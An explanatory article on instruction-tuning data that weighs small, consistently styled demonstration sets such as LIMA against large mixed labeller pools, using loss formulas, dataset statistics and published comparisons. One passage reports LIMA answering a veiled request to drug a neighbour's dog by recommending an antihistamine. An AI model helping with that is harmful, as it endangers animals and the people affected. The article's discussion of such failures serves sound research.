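# Small, stylistically uniform instruction datasets versus large, mixed labeller pools

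## What exactly is being compared?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of raw writing, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since many web pages list questions one after another. Developers usually begin turning it into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with an example answer, and train the base model further to reproduce the answers.

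Demonstrations take money and effort to produce, so developers want to know how many they need and who should write them. Since 2023, several research groups have reported that training on one or a few thousand carefully chosen demonstrations in a consistent style works as well as training on far larger collections. The best-known report, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), used 1,000. If consistency explains these results, a developer who employs many writers with different habits gets a worse model. Whether consistency does explain them depends on what else differed between the small datasets and the large ones.

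### What supervised fine-tuning does

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Let x be the prompt, let y₁ to y_T be the tokens of the example answer, and let θ stand for the model's adjustable parameters. The SFT loss for one demonstration is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

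The loss for an answer is the negative sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens, each given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Training adjusts θ in small steps to lower this loss over the whole dataset, which raises the probability of the example answers. For example, if the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the tokens of a four-token answer, their product is 1/64, so the loss is ln 64, or about 4.16. The average per token is 1.04, and its exponential, about 2.8, is the answer's perplexity, a common measure of how poorly a model predicts a text.

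The formula has no term for whether an answer is true or useful. A greeting enters the sum in the same way as a fact, and a long answer contributes more terms than a short one. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce everything the demonstrations have in common, including their style.

Three hypothetical labellers answer the question "Can I freeze cooked rice?" The first writes, "Yes. Cool it quickly, freeze it the same day and reheat it until it is steaming hot." The second opens with "Hi there! Great question!" and gives three bullet points, on cooling the rice within an hour, freezing it in portions and reheating it thoroughly. The third writes a short essay that begins "Most cooked rice freezes well, although the texture may suffer a little depending on the variety", explains that some bacterial spores survive cooking, and ends by suggesting that the reader consult a food-safety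 agency.

All three answers are correct, so a check for errors would pass them all. But they start with different words ("Yes", "Hi", "Most"), so no single prediction of the first word can match all three.

The differences are in style, which *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) splits into two parts. Linguistic form covers wording, tone, sentence structure, punctuation and layout, including the greeting and the bullets. Instructional surprisal is how unexpected the content of an answer is, given the prompt. In the paper's example, one writer answers a question about sorting algorithms with merge sort, a standard choice, and another with StoogeSort, which is obscure and impractical. In the rice example, the paragraph on spores is the less expected content. The less a dataset's answers vary in both respects, the more consistent its style. *SCAR* scores helpfulness and correctness separately,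 which matters because the answers in a dataset can be consistent in style and still all be bad.

### Five properties that change together

When someone compares a small curated dataset with a large mixed one, at least five things usually differ:

- the number of examples;
- the correctness and helpfulness of the answers;
- prompt diversity, meaning the range of tasks and topics in the prompts;
- the number of people (or models) who wrote the answers;
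- the spread of style across the answers.

In practice, these properties are linked. One person can't write 50,000 good answers, so a large human-written dataset needs many writers. Some will be careless or know little about the subject, which lowers the average quality. Different writers also tend to receive different prompts, so a larger pool often covers more topics. If a model trained on 1,000 answers by three colleagues beats one trained on 50,000 answers from a crowd, the reason may be the colleagues' shared style, but it may also be that they knew more or checked their work.

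The question about labeller pools concerns the number of writers and how much the style varies. Few studies change only one of these, and even when a study tries to isolate a single property, other differences can affect the result. Zhou and colleagues tested prompt diversity by comparing answers from two websites, and conceded that other differences between the sites might have influenced what they found.

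The number of writers does not determine how much a dataset's style varies. One person can write tersely one day and expansively the next, while a hundred people who follow a strict template can produce answers that read as if one person wrote them. Problems caused by having many writers would call for fewer writers, whereas problems caused by varied style would call for a better style guide or an editor.

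### Who writes the demonstrations

Real datasets differ considerably on these properties. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, relied on a small, closely managed pool of labellers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors from the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The researchers screened candidates by checking how often each agreed with them about sensitive text and about the ranking of model outputs, and by grading the candidate's own answers to delicate prompts. The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Those who passed received training, detailed written instructions and a chat room where they could ask the researchers questions.

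The InstructGPT training set for SFT has 12,725 prompts, of which labellers wrote 11,295 and customers supplied 1,430. The total overstates the amount of independent writing, because labellers often wrote one instruction with several question-and-response pairs, and the researchers made multiple training examples from it by placing different pairs in the prompt as worked examples. The median demonstration is 18 tokens long for labellers' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts, though both groups include answers of 2,048 tokens. Much of that range probably comes from the tasks, since a classification needs one word and a story needs hundreds. A simple measure of how much answer length varies across a dataset doesn't separate these task differences from the labellers' personal habits.

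OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an openly available assistant, drew on a much larger pool of contributors. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report 161,443 messages in 35 languages from over 13,500 volunteers, of which 69,614 are answers in the assistant's role. The conversations branch because more than one volunteer can answer the same message. Other volunteers rank the answers, and the dataset keeps them all, so it contains cases like the three rice answers by design.

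A small number of very active users contributed a significant share of the messages, so the effective number of writers is well below 13,500. Some volunteers also pasted in text from ChatGPT. The organisers banned those they caught and searched for telltale phrases, but they acknowledge that some of this text may remain. Their written guidelines did tell contributors to be polite, friendly and concise, and to keep the assistant's style and tone consistent. Kilcher and colleagues found that the trained models' outputs followed these guidelines closely, which is encouraging for style guides, but this finding does not show how much the volunteers' own answers varied.

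The software company Databricks had its own employees write training data for its Dolly model. "Thousands" of them wrote the prompt-and-response records, according to the dataset card, and the model card puts the total at about 15,000 records. The tasks include brainstorming, classification, question answering and summarisation. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), chief executive Ali Ghodsi put the number of contributors at "close to 5,000 employees across 40 countries". Management made the work a game in which employees submitted examples and adjusted those of their peers. This editing may have smoothed out some individual habits, though nobody in these accounts reports measuring this effect.

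Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, not a labelling project. Members of the public answer one another's questions and vote on the answers. Zhou and colleagues count 179 sites, and Li and colleagues put the number of coding question-and-answer pairs at 11 million. Researchers can use the votes as a rough signal of quality, but the writers were addressing fellow programmers or cooks and had no assistant's voice to imitate. Zhou and colleagues filtered out answers that were written in the first person or referred to other answers.

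*Alpaca*, from a group at Stanford University, shows that a large dataset doesn't need the usual large pool of writers. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) gave text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers as examples. They used it to generate 52,000 new instructions and an answer to each, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion parameters, on the result. Alpaca's answers are typically shorter than ChatGPT's, an unintended effect that Taori and colleagues attribute to the short answers of text-davinci-003.

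Dividing the number of answers by the number of writers gives a sense of how much the sources differ. The simple averages below hide very uneven contributions, particularly in OpenAssistant, where many volunteers did other tasks such as ranking.

| Dataset | Answers | Writers | Average per writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (SFT training set) | 12,725 | about 40 | about 320 |
| OpenAssistant | 69,614 | over 13,500 | about 5 |
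| Dolly | about 15,000 | about 5,000 | about 3 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | one model | 52,000 |

Comparing a model trained on Alpaca with one trained on Dolly would not isolate the harm done by having many writers, because the datasets differ in other ways. Alpaca has more than three times as many examples, its prompts come from a different process, and the errors in its answers were made by a language model rather than by office workers. Machine-written answers may also be easier for another language model to learn, whether or not they are consistent with one another.

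### How researchers judge the result

The SFT loss on unseen demonstrations is a poor measure of answer quality. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes over their data and found that this loss stopped improving after the first pass, while further training improved people's ratings of the answers. Studies of demonstration data therefore evaluate the trained model's answers.

The most direct measure is human preference. Annotators compare two or more models' answers to a prompt and say which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues report how often people preferred each model's answers to those of a fixed baseline, their largest SFT model. Taori and colleagues had five of Alpaca's student authors compare it blind with text-davinci-003, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. Some studies, including Zhou and colleagues', also allow ties, so the percentages for "preferred" and "preferred or equal"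 can be very different for the same data. Annotators also disagree with one another. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

Since human comparisons are slow and expensive, many later studies use a model judge, a language model that receives both answers and is instructed to choose between them. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge chooses its answer. This rate depends on the opponent, so the same system may win 6% of the time against a leading commercial model and 60% against a weak baseline. Li and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model as judge, at about 90 cents an evaluation. On AlpacaEval, a standard set of open-ended instructions, it agreed with human judgements 67.5% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 65.7% of the time. A judge that agrees with humans this often can still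 have systematic biases, and a bias towards long answers is among the best known.

The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's length bias. It uses a regression to estimate how the judge's preference changes with the difference in length between the two answers, then predicts what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. It does not correct for any other preferences the judge has, such as for bullet points or a cheerful opening.

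Code allows a stricter test, because a computer can run it. On a benchmark such as HumanEval the model writes a short program for each problem, and the program passes if it gives the right output on a set of prepared tests. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes. To estimate it, researchers draw n attempts, where n is at least k, count the number c that pass, and compute

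$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the problems. With 20 attempts of which 2 pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 76%. Pass@1 measures reliability on a single try. Pass@10 also benefits a model whose attempts differ from one another, which may matter when the training data differ in how uniform they are. In neither case can a pleasant tone earn a point, so a gain in pass@k from more consistent training answers is harder to put down to a judge's taste.

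Which dataset comes out ahead can depend on the measure. Kilcher and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon-40B, an open base model, once on only the top-ranked OpenAssistant conversations and once on OpenAssistant mixed with other instruction datasets. The model trained on top-ranked conversations scored higher on the Vicuna Elo ranking, a chess-style rating from pairwise comparisons (1192 to 1053). The model trained on the mixture scored higher on OpenAI's Evals suite (0.44 to 0.26) and on HumanEval (0.13 to 0.09).

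## What did LIMA show, and did it test labeller inconsistency?

The claim that a small, uniform dataset is enough goes back to LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), which Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 demonstrations. They skipped the further training on human preferences that OpenAI and others used, so the assistant's behaviour came entirely from the base model and those 1,000 examples.

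LIMA aimed to collect prompts that varied widely and answers that were "stylistically aligned with each other". Despite this attention to style, the paper contains very little evidence about labellers who write differently.

### How the researchers assembled the 1,000 demonstrations

Three quarters of the demonstrations came from public websites. The rest came from the researchers themselves and from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks. The last column below is calculated from the other figures and doesn't account for the researchers cutting off texts longer than 2,048 tokens.

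| Source | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) | Share of all answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit stories | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 | 1% |
| The researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |

For Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues sampled from 75 science and technology sites and 99 others, balancing the sample so that the busiest sites didn't dominate. On each site they took the highest-scoring questions whose titles made sense on their own, and kept the top answer if it scored at least 10. An automatic filter then removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or referred to other answers. The researchers also removed links, images and web formatting, except lists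 and code blocks.

wikiHow is a site of how-to articles that anyone can edit, under heavy moderation. The title of an article became the prompt and its text became the answer. Where an article opened with "This article", the researchers changed the words to "The following answer". Reddit needed more care, since its most popular replies are often jokes. The researchers chose 150 pieces by hand from a section where users post the premise of a story and others write it.

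The researchers wrote the last 200 answers themselves and tried to keep a consistent tone. Many of these answers acknowledge the question before answering it. For example, when someone fears feeling alone and overwhelmed at a first academic conference, the answer says that the experience can be bewildering before giving a list of tips. The researchers also lightly edited some of the 50 examples from Super-Natural Instructions to match this style.

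So the deliberate house style covers at most 250 of the 1,000 examples and about a tenth of the text the model was trained to reproduce. WikiHow articles make up more than half of that text.

### How the model compared with its rivals

For each of 300 test prompts, crowd workers saw LIMA's answer next to a rival's and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better. Four of the rivals were commercial models as they stood in April 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and DaVinci003, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. The researchers made the fifth themselves, by fine-tuning the same LLaMA 65B base model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues report these results:

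| Rival | LIMA preferred | Neither | Rival preferred | LIMA equal or preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% |

With GPT-4 as the judge instead of crowd workers, the ranking was much the same, but LIMA's margins over DaVinci003 (54% to 23%) and Alpaca (64% to 17%) were wider. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers by hand, rating 25 excellent, passing 19 and failing 6. Most of the 50 prompts resembled something in the training data. On 20 prompts that didn't, they rated 9 answers excellent and failed 4.

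The best-known of these numbers, LIMA's 43% against GPT-4, consists mostly of ties. Counted the same way, GPT-4 was equal or preferred 82% of the time. *MetaAI*, a forum post highly critical of the paper, estimates the results without ties by assuming that the strength of people's preferences follows a bell curve and that a tie means a weak preference either way. On these assumptions, LIMA would win 29% of comparisons with GPT-4, 54% with DaVinci003 and 64% with Alpaca. The post also criticises the researchers for running none of the standard benchmarks, such as tests of general knowledge. One commenter replied that human comparisons are generally better than most benchmarks, and that GPT-4, the best model then available, was a very hard comparison.

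The commenter has a point about GPT-4, but comparing LIMA with it is weak evidence about training data. GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 differ from LIMA in base model and training method as well as in demonstrations. Only Alpaca 65B has the same base model as LIMA, so only that comparison is direct evidence of which dataset was better.

The test prompts may also have suited LIMA. One group of the paper's authors wrote prompts for training, and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts (the other 70 came from Reddit). Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups were in close contact beforehand and that the data show some shared assumptions. A house style developed for one group's prompts would probably fit the other group's too.

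### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain their result with their "superficial alignment hypothesis". It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already produce many kinds of text, including the kind a helpful assistant would write, and fine-tuning only has to select that kind. If so, a fairly small number of examples should be enough.

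The hypothesis also suggests a reason to want uniform answers. If demonstrations work by showing the model one format, then demonstrations in several formats should work less well. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the finding that 1,000 examples suffice, because a model might need few examples and still handle variety among them well.

Some of the best evidence for the hypothesis comes from adding just 30 examples to the data. Each of the original 1,000 demonstrations contained a single exchange. The researchers wrote 10 multi-turn conversations, adapted 20 more from Stack Exchange comment threads, and trained a new model on all 1,030 examples. They then held ten conversations with each model, starting from the same prompts. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Ten conversations are a small sample, and the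 researchers graded them themselves, but the change is large. Thirty examples can hardly have taught the model much about the world, so they probably brought out an ability it already had.

Adding six training examples changed how the model laid out its answers. An early version, trained on 994 demonstrations, couldn't reliably summarise an article in bullet points or write to a specified structure. The researchers added six demonstrations with formatting requirements, such as a product page with set headings. The model could then write a marketing plan with every section the user had asked for, although the training data contained no marketing plans. The evidence is two pairs of sample outputs, without scores. If six examples can help this much, a handful in an unwanted style could presumably do some harm, but the researchers didn't test this.

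Refusals were harder to teach. The training data included 13 prompts that were toxic or malicious to some degree, with carefully written answers that declined all or part of the request and explained why. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent and 18 of the other 20. It was more likely to fail when the bad intent was implicit. One user was angry about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food. The model recommended an antihistamine, beginning "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before." The answer reads like a web forum post, and it uses the first person, which the filters had removed from the Stack Exchange answers.

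Thirteen examples may have shown the model how to refuse without teaching it to recognise every prompt it should refuse. *MetaAI* also points out that the researchers didn't test the rival models on the 30 prompts, so there is no way to tell whether 80% was good or bad for its time.

### What the smaller experiments varied

The comparison with Alpaca doesn't explain why one dataset did better, so Zhou and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time. They used the smaller LLaMA 7B and trained it on at least 2,000 examples, because training on 1,000 was less stable at this size. Each trained model generated five answers to every test prompt, and ChatGPT graded them for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

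The ablation most relevant to style compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers with 2,000 unfiltered ones. The model trained on filtered answers scored 3.83 and the other scored 3.33, a substantial gap on a scale that spans five points. But the filters probably changed both quality and style. The score filter removed answers that readers had not voted for, which should raise quality. Excluding answers that used the first person or referred to other answers made the style more uniform. The length limits removed short answers, which changes the style and probably also removes some incomplete answers. LIMA presents the experiment as a test of quality, but it could equally well be called a test of style.

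The grading instructions make it harder still to separate the two. An answer scores 5 if it is highly relevant, detailed and insightful but poorly organised. To score 6, it must be easy to follow, "explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". The helpfulness score therefore partly measures layout. A model that has learned to write long answers with lists could gain points even if its training answers varied greatly in other ways.

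To test the effect of prompt diversity, the researchers trained one model on filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 wikiHow articles. The wikiHow model did worse, scoring 3.49. They attribute the difference to the prompts, since every wikiHow prompt asks how to do something. The result is some evidence against the idea that uniform style matters most, because wikiHow articles share a layout that moderators enforce and are probably more alike in form than answers from 174 Stack Exchange sites. It doesn't refute the idea, because the articles are also more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange answers and cover a narrower set of tasks. But it does suggest that uniformity can't make up for a lack of variety in the prompts.

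The last ablation repeatedly doubled the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples, from 2,000 to 32,000, and scores stayed roughly flat. The larger samples must also have included answers from many more people, with no visible harm. But even the sample of 2,000 would have had a great many writers, so the experiment can't show what happens when a project goes from a few writers to many.

The plateau may not be general either. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model write instructions that passages from the web would answer, then had a model rate the resulting pairs. Five of the eight authors had also worked on LIMA. Adding more data didn't help when they trained LLaMA 7B on unrated pairs, but when they used only the highest-rated pairs, the win rate against DaVinci003 kept rising as the dataset grew.

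To compare datasets, they fitted a simple formula to the results,

$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

where w is the win rate in percentage points, N is the number of examples, and α measures how much a proportional increase in N helps. Their own data had an α of 6.95. OpenAssistant, with its thousands of volunteers, had 4.43, LIMA's data had 2.86 and Alpaca's had 1.99. LIMA's figure can only reflect sizes up to 1,000, so it is less certain than the others. Still, nothing here suggests that answers from a large volunteer pool stop being useful early. Adding OpenAssistant data helped about one and a half times as much as adding LIMA data.

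### Was it uniform writers against mixed ones?

LIMA's win over Alpaca does not test labeller inconsistency, because Alpaca has no labeller pool. Taori and colleagues took every answer from a single model, text-davinci-003. People nevertheless often cite the win as evidence that a little consistent data beats a lot of inconsistent data. People also preferred LIMA's answers to those of text-davinci-003 itself, which Zhou and colleagues call DaVinci003.

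LIMA, by contrast, had many writers. Its 400 Stack Exchange answers come from up to 174 sites, its wikiHow articles were written by an open community, and its Reddit stories were written by any users who chose to contribute. If most of these 750 texts had different authors, the dataset averages fewer than two answers per writer, which is lower than even Dolly's average of about three per employee. In terms of writers, then, the headline comparison showed a small mixed pool beating a large single source.

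The comparison between LIMA and Alpaca doesn't show that mixing writers helps, because the datasets differ in too many other ways. Voters, moderators and researchers had all helped to select LIMA's answers, while Alpaca's were whatever text-davinci-003 produced. LIMA's answers average nearly 700 tokens, and Alpaca's tend to be short. A model that imitates text-davinci-003 is also unlikely to become better than it. The preference for LIMA could come from the quality of its answers, their length or the range of its prompts. Consistency might have contributed too, but the researchers didn't measure how much the answers in either dataset varied.

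A later comparison by Li, Yu and colleagues, using the same base model, comes closer to testing a small curated set against a large pool. They list win rates against DaVinci003 on 805 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. LIMA scored 62.7%, while Guanaco, trained on 9,000 OpenAssistant examples, scored 71.8%. So a larger set from a volunteer project beat the small set with a house style. The number of examples could easily explain this result, and Guanaco's data also included later turns of conversations. But more examples didn't always go with a higher score. At 33 billion parameters, Guanaco scored 66.0%, ahead of OpenAssistant's own SFT model, which scored 55.0% and is listed with 161,000 examples. Selecting among the volunteers' answers may have mattered more than having all of them.

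The LIMA paper directly addresses consistency in only one passage, which is about acknowledging the question before answering it. Zhou and colleagues write that this consistent format generally improved performance in "preliminary experiments", but they don't describe the experiments or publish any numbers from them. They suspect that the opening helps the model form a chain of thought, much as asking a model to think step by step can improve its answers. If that is right, the benefit comes from this particular opening rather than from consistency, and starting every answer with the same useless phrase would not help.

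An experiment to separate these explanations would not have needed much more data. The researchers could have written two sets of answers to their own 200 prompts, one in the agreed tone and one with each person writing as they liked, checked that the two were equally correct and complete, and trained a model on each. Varying the number of writers separately from the tone would have shown whether the number mattered. This would have taken a lot of writing by hand, and they name the mental effort of producing such examples as the main limitation of their approach.

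### What Meta said about its annotation vendors

Later in 2023, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported something similar from Meta's much larger project to train chat models. The team began SFT with publicly available instruction data, but found much of the third-party data lacking in quality and diversity. They set aside millions of these examples and used a smaller number from annotators supplied by outside vendors, and results "notably improved". They concluded that tens of thousands of annotations were enough and stopped at 27,540, more than 27 times the size of LIMA's dataset. They noted that their experience was similar in spirit to LIMA's.

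Touvron and colleagues also observed that data from different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to "markedly different" performance in the trained model. This is one of the few public remarks by a large developer on the subject, but they give no figures and don't say how the vendors' data differed. One vendor's staff may have written in a more consistent style, but they may also have made fewer mistakes or written better prompts.

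To check quality, the team compared 180 human-written examples with answers generated by their SFT model. The model's answers were often as good, which surprised them. They then shifted effort from writing demonstrations to comparing pairs of answers, and eventually collected over 1.4 million comparisons.

Touvron and colleagues come close to a theory of labeller inconsistency when they explain why training on comparisons worked so well. They write that even skilled annotators differ significantly in how they write, and that a model trained on their demonstrations learns this variety, including the worst of it. Such a model, they argue, can do no better than the best writers. People are arguably more consistent when they compare two answers than when they write one, so comparisons can teach a model to avoid the poor answers it learned from the demonstrations. As support, the team shows that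 the distribution of scores shifted upwards during this training and the lowest-scoring answers gradually disappeared.

Those scores come from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, so they show bad answers becoming rarer. They don't show what happens when annotators write equally good answers in different styles. A style guide wouldn't fix the damage a careless annotator does to a dataset. The team also didn't train one model on a single annotator's demonstrations and another on the whole pool's, which would have shown how much the variety among annotators hurt performance.

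## Why would inconsistent labellers cost anything?

Touvron and colleagues suspected that variety among their annotators limited their model's performance, and Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid such variety. Neither group explains how equally good answers in different styles would harm a model. We can deduce much of what would happen from the SFT loss alone, at least for an ideal model that has seen unlimited examples and fits them perfectly. These deductions are mathematical, though researchers have tested a few of them, mostly on images and robots.

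### A mixture, not a midpoint

Suppose that several labellers answer the same prompt x. Labeller k writes a share w_k of the answers and gives answer y with probability p_k(y|x). If the training data don't record who wrote what, the model simply sees answers drawn from the mixture

$$m(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(y \mid x)$$

If the model gives answer y the probability q(y|x), its average loss on this prompt is

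$$-\sum_y m(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x) = H(m) + D(m \,\|\, q)$$

H(m) is the entropy of the mixture, which measures how unpredictable the answers are and doesn't depend on the model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the mixture. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match exactly, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture.

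If the three labellers who explained how to freeze rice each write a third of the answers, the best model will start a third of its answers with "Yes", a third with "Hi" and a third with "Most", without blending the three styles into one.

In the ideal case, a model trained with the SFT loss on inconsistent labellers reproduces their mix of styles rather than a bland average. Suppose half the labellers write 40-word answers and the other half write 200-word answers. The model would write 40 words half the time and 200 the other half. A model trained to predict the length of the next answer by minimising the average squared error would instead predict the mean, 120 words, which is a length nobody wrote.

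Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested something close to this on 10,000 small photographs. Many people had sorted each photograph into one of ten categories, sometimes disagreeing. Some models trained on the full distribution of votes for each photograph, and others trained on one vote at a time, drawn afresh on each pass through the data. The two methods have the same expected loss. The models also predicted the distribution of votes about equally well, with errors of 0.510 and 0.505 respectively, so a model can evidently learn the proportions from single votes.

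The error rose from 0.503 to 0.669 when each vote was kept for 50 passes, which gave each photograph only four draws in all of training. An SFT dataset often has just one fixed answer per prompt, so the model has to learn the proportions from similar prompts. That should be harder than the ideal case suggests.

The mixture also includes the labellers' mistakes, in proportion to how often they make them. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method that estimates each annotator's reliability and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. On five question-answering benchmarks with simulated errors, their method did better in 152 of 162 settings, by 5.0 percentage points on average. These were multiple-choice questions with a right answer, so the gain shows how much performance is lost by ignoring differences in annotators' reliability. It doesn't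 show the effect of mixing labellers who are both right but lay out their answers differently.

### How much of the loss is inconsistency?

The entropy of the mixture splits into two parts:

$$H(m) = \sum_k w_k H(p_k) + I(K; Y \mid x)$$

The first part is the average entropy of each labeller's own answers, which would remain even if the model were given the labeller's identity. The second part is the mutual information between the labeller, K, and the answer, Y, which is how much one can learn, on average, about who wrote an answer from the answer itself. It measures the inconsistency between labellers and is zero if they all write alike.

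More data of the same kind reduces neither part. A developer can remove the second part only by making the labellers write more alike or by telling the model who wrote each answer, as methods that model each writer do.

For example, suppose two labellers write equally many answers. Anna opens with a direct answer 90% of the time and with a greeting otherwise. Ben opens with a direct answer 10% of the time. Overall, half the answers open directly, so the mixture has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. Anna's own openings have an entropy of only 0.469 bits, and so do Ben's:

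$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469$$

The inconsistency between them therefore adds 0.531 bits, which is slightly more than half of the loss on the opening.

Differences between labellers make up a much smaller share of the loss over a whole answer. Once the opening has indicated who wrote it, that person's later choices are easier to predict. If Anna and Ben also differ 90 to 10 on whether to use bullet points, that choice adds only 0.21 bits more. However long the answer, the total can't exceed 1 bit, because one bit is enough to identify which of two people wrote it. For 40 equally productive labellers, about as many as OpenAI had for InstructGPT, the limit is log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits per answer. A 200-token answer at 1.5 bits per token, the average in the earlier four-token example, has a loss of 300 bits, of which at most 2% would come from differences between the labellers.

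This calculation counts differences between people, not all variation in style. If Ben writes tersely on Mondays and expansively on Fridays, his own entropy is higher, which adds to the first part of the loss. The same formula measures the effect of style itself if K stands for the style of an answer instead of its writer.

A higher minimum loss isn't harmful in itself. In robot imitation learning, the demonstrator's entropy is a constant in the loss, so it doesn't affect which model is best (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023, *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*). InstructGPT's training also showed that loss doesn't track quality closely. If inconsistent labellers make a model worse, the harm must come from variation in its answers or from the gap between the real model and the ideal one.

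### Does the model stay in one style?

An ideal model doesn't mix Anna's habits with Ben's at random within an answer. Before it writes anything, either style is equally likely. Once it has written a direct opening, the probability that it is in Anna's style is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

If the text then uses the layout Anna prefers, and the two habits are independent for each writer, the odds in favour of Anna rise from 9:1 to 81:1, a probability of about 98.8%. A third matching cue raises them to 729:1. In effect, the model picks a style in its first few words and then keeps to it. Predicting the next token well is enough to produce this behaviour, so the model never has to identify Anna.

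The answers still vary in style, so a user might get a terse reply to one question and a chatty one to the next for no apparent reason. The variation is more systematic if the labellers specialise. When Anna writes all the programming answers and Ben all the cooking answers, the model can infer from the prompt which style to use, and the inconsistency term falls to zero. But the assistant then has a different manner for each subject, which a company that wants a uniform voice may dislike just as much.

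Some research supports the idea that language models infer who is writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues from a survey of earlier findings that a model can infer properties of a text's likely author, and that these inferences influence how it continues the text. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models recognise groups of truthful or untruthful writers from context and write consistently with them. It supports this with synthetic experiments and with probes that predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be true. Both works are about what models learn from pretraining text. Fine-tuning on a labeller pool should work the same way, but the closest tests of this use several teacher models instead of several people.

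Real models can fall short of the ideal in at least three ways, and each can produce blends that no labeller would write.

One reason is that the model may fit the data poorly. Suppose it learns how often each opening and each layout occurs, but not that they go together. In both Anna's and Ben's own answers, the opening and the layout point to different writers 18% of the time. An ideal model would produce these mismatches at the same rate. A model that chooses the opening and the layout independently would produce them 50% of the time, so it would often put a greeting before an answer in Anna's style.

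Another is having too few examples of each style. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh give a formula for the noise that training on single answers adds to each update. When the model's probabilities p are already correct, the average squared size of the update (measured at the model's output) is

$$1 - \sum_y p(y)^2$$

For the mixture of Anna and Ben this is 0.5, and for either labeller alone it is 0.18. So to estimate how often answers open directly with equal precision, a model needs roughly 2.8 times as many examples from the pool as from one labeller. This ratio assumes simple counting, but a pretrained model doesn't start from scratch. If Zhou and colleagues are right that it has already learned many formats, a few examples of each may be enough.

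The last possible cause of blended styles is a lack of cues. If two labellers open their answers in the same way but differ later, the model can't infer from the opening whose style to continue in. It will blend the two styles only if it also fails to use the later cues. Short answers leave little room for cues, but also little room to switch styles.

### When labellers disagree about refusing

Style, broadly defined, includes what kind of answer a model gives, so it covers refusals. Suppose someone asks how to open a locked shed without the key, and half the labellers would explain how while the other half would refuse. The ideal model reproduces this split and refuses half the time, but a user who gets a refusal can ask again. Over five independent attempts, the model would respond the same way every time in only 1 case in 16, and it would help at least once in 31 cases out of 32. For anyone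 willing to keep asking, the model is in effect about as permissive as the more permissive half of the labellers.

This assumes the model samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities. Developers can lower the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If 60% of labellers refuse, a temperature of 0.5 raises the refusal rate to 69%, and a temperature close to zero makes the model refuse every time. An exact 50–50 split stays the same at any temperature above zero.

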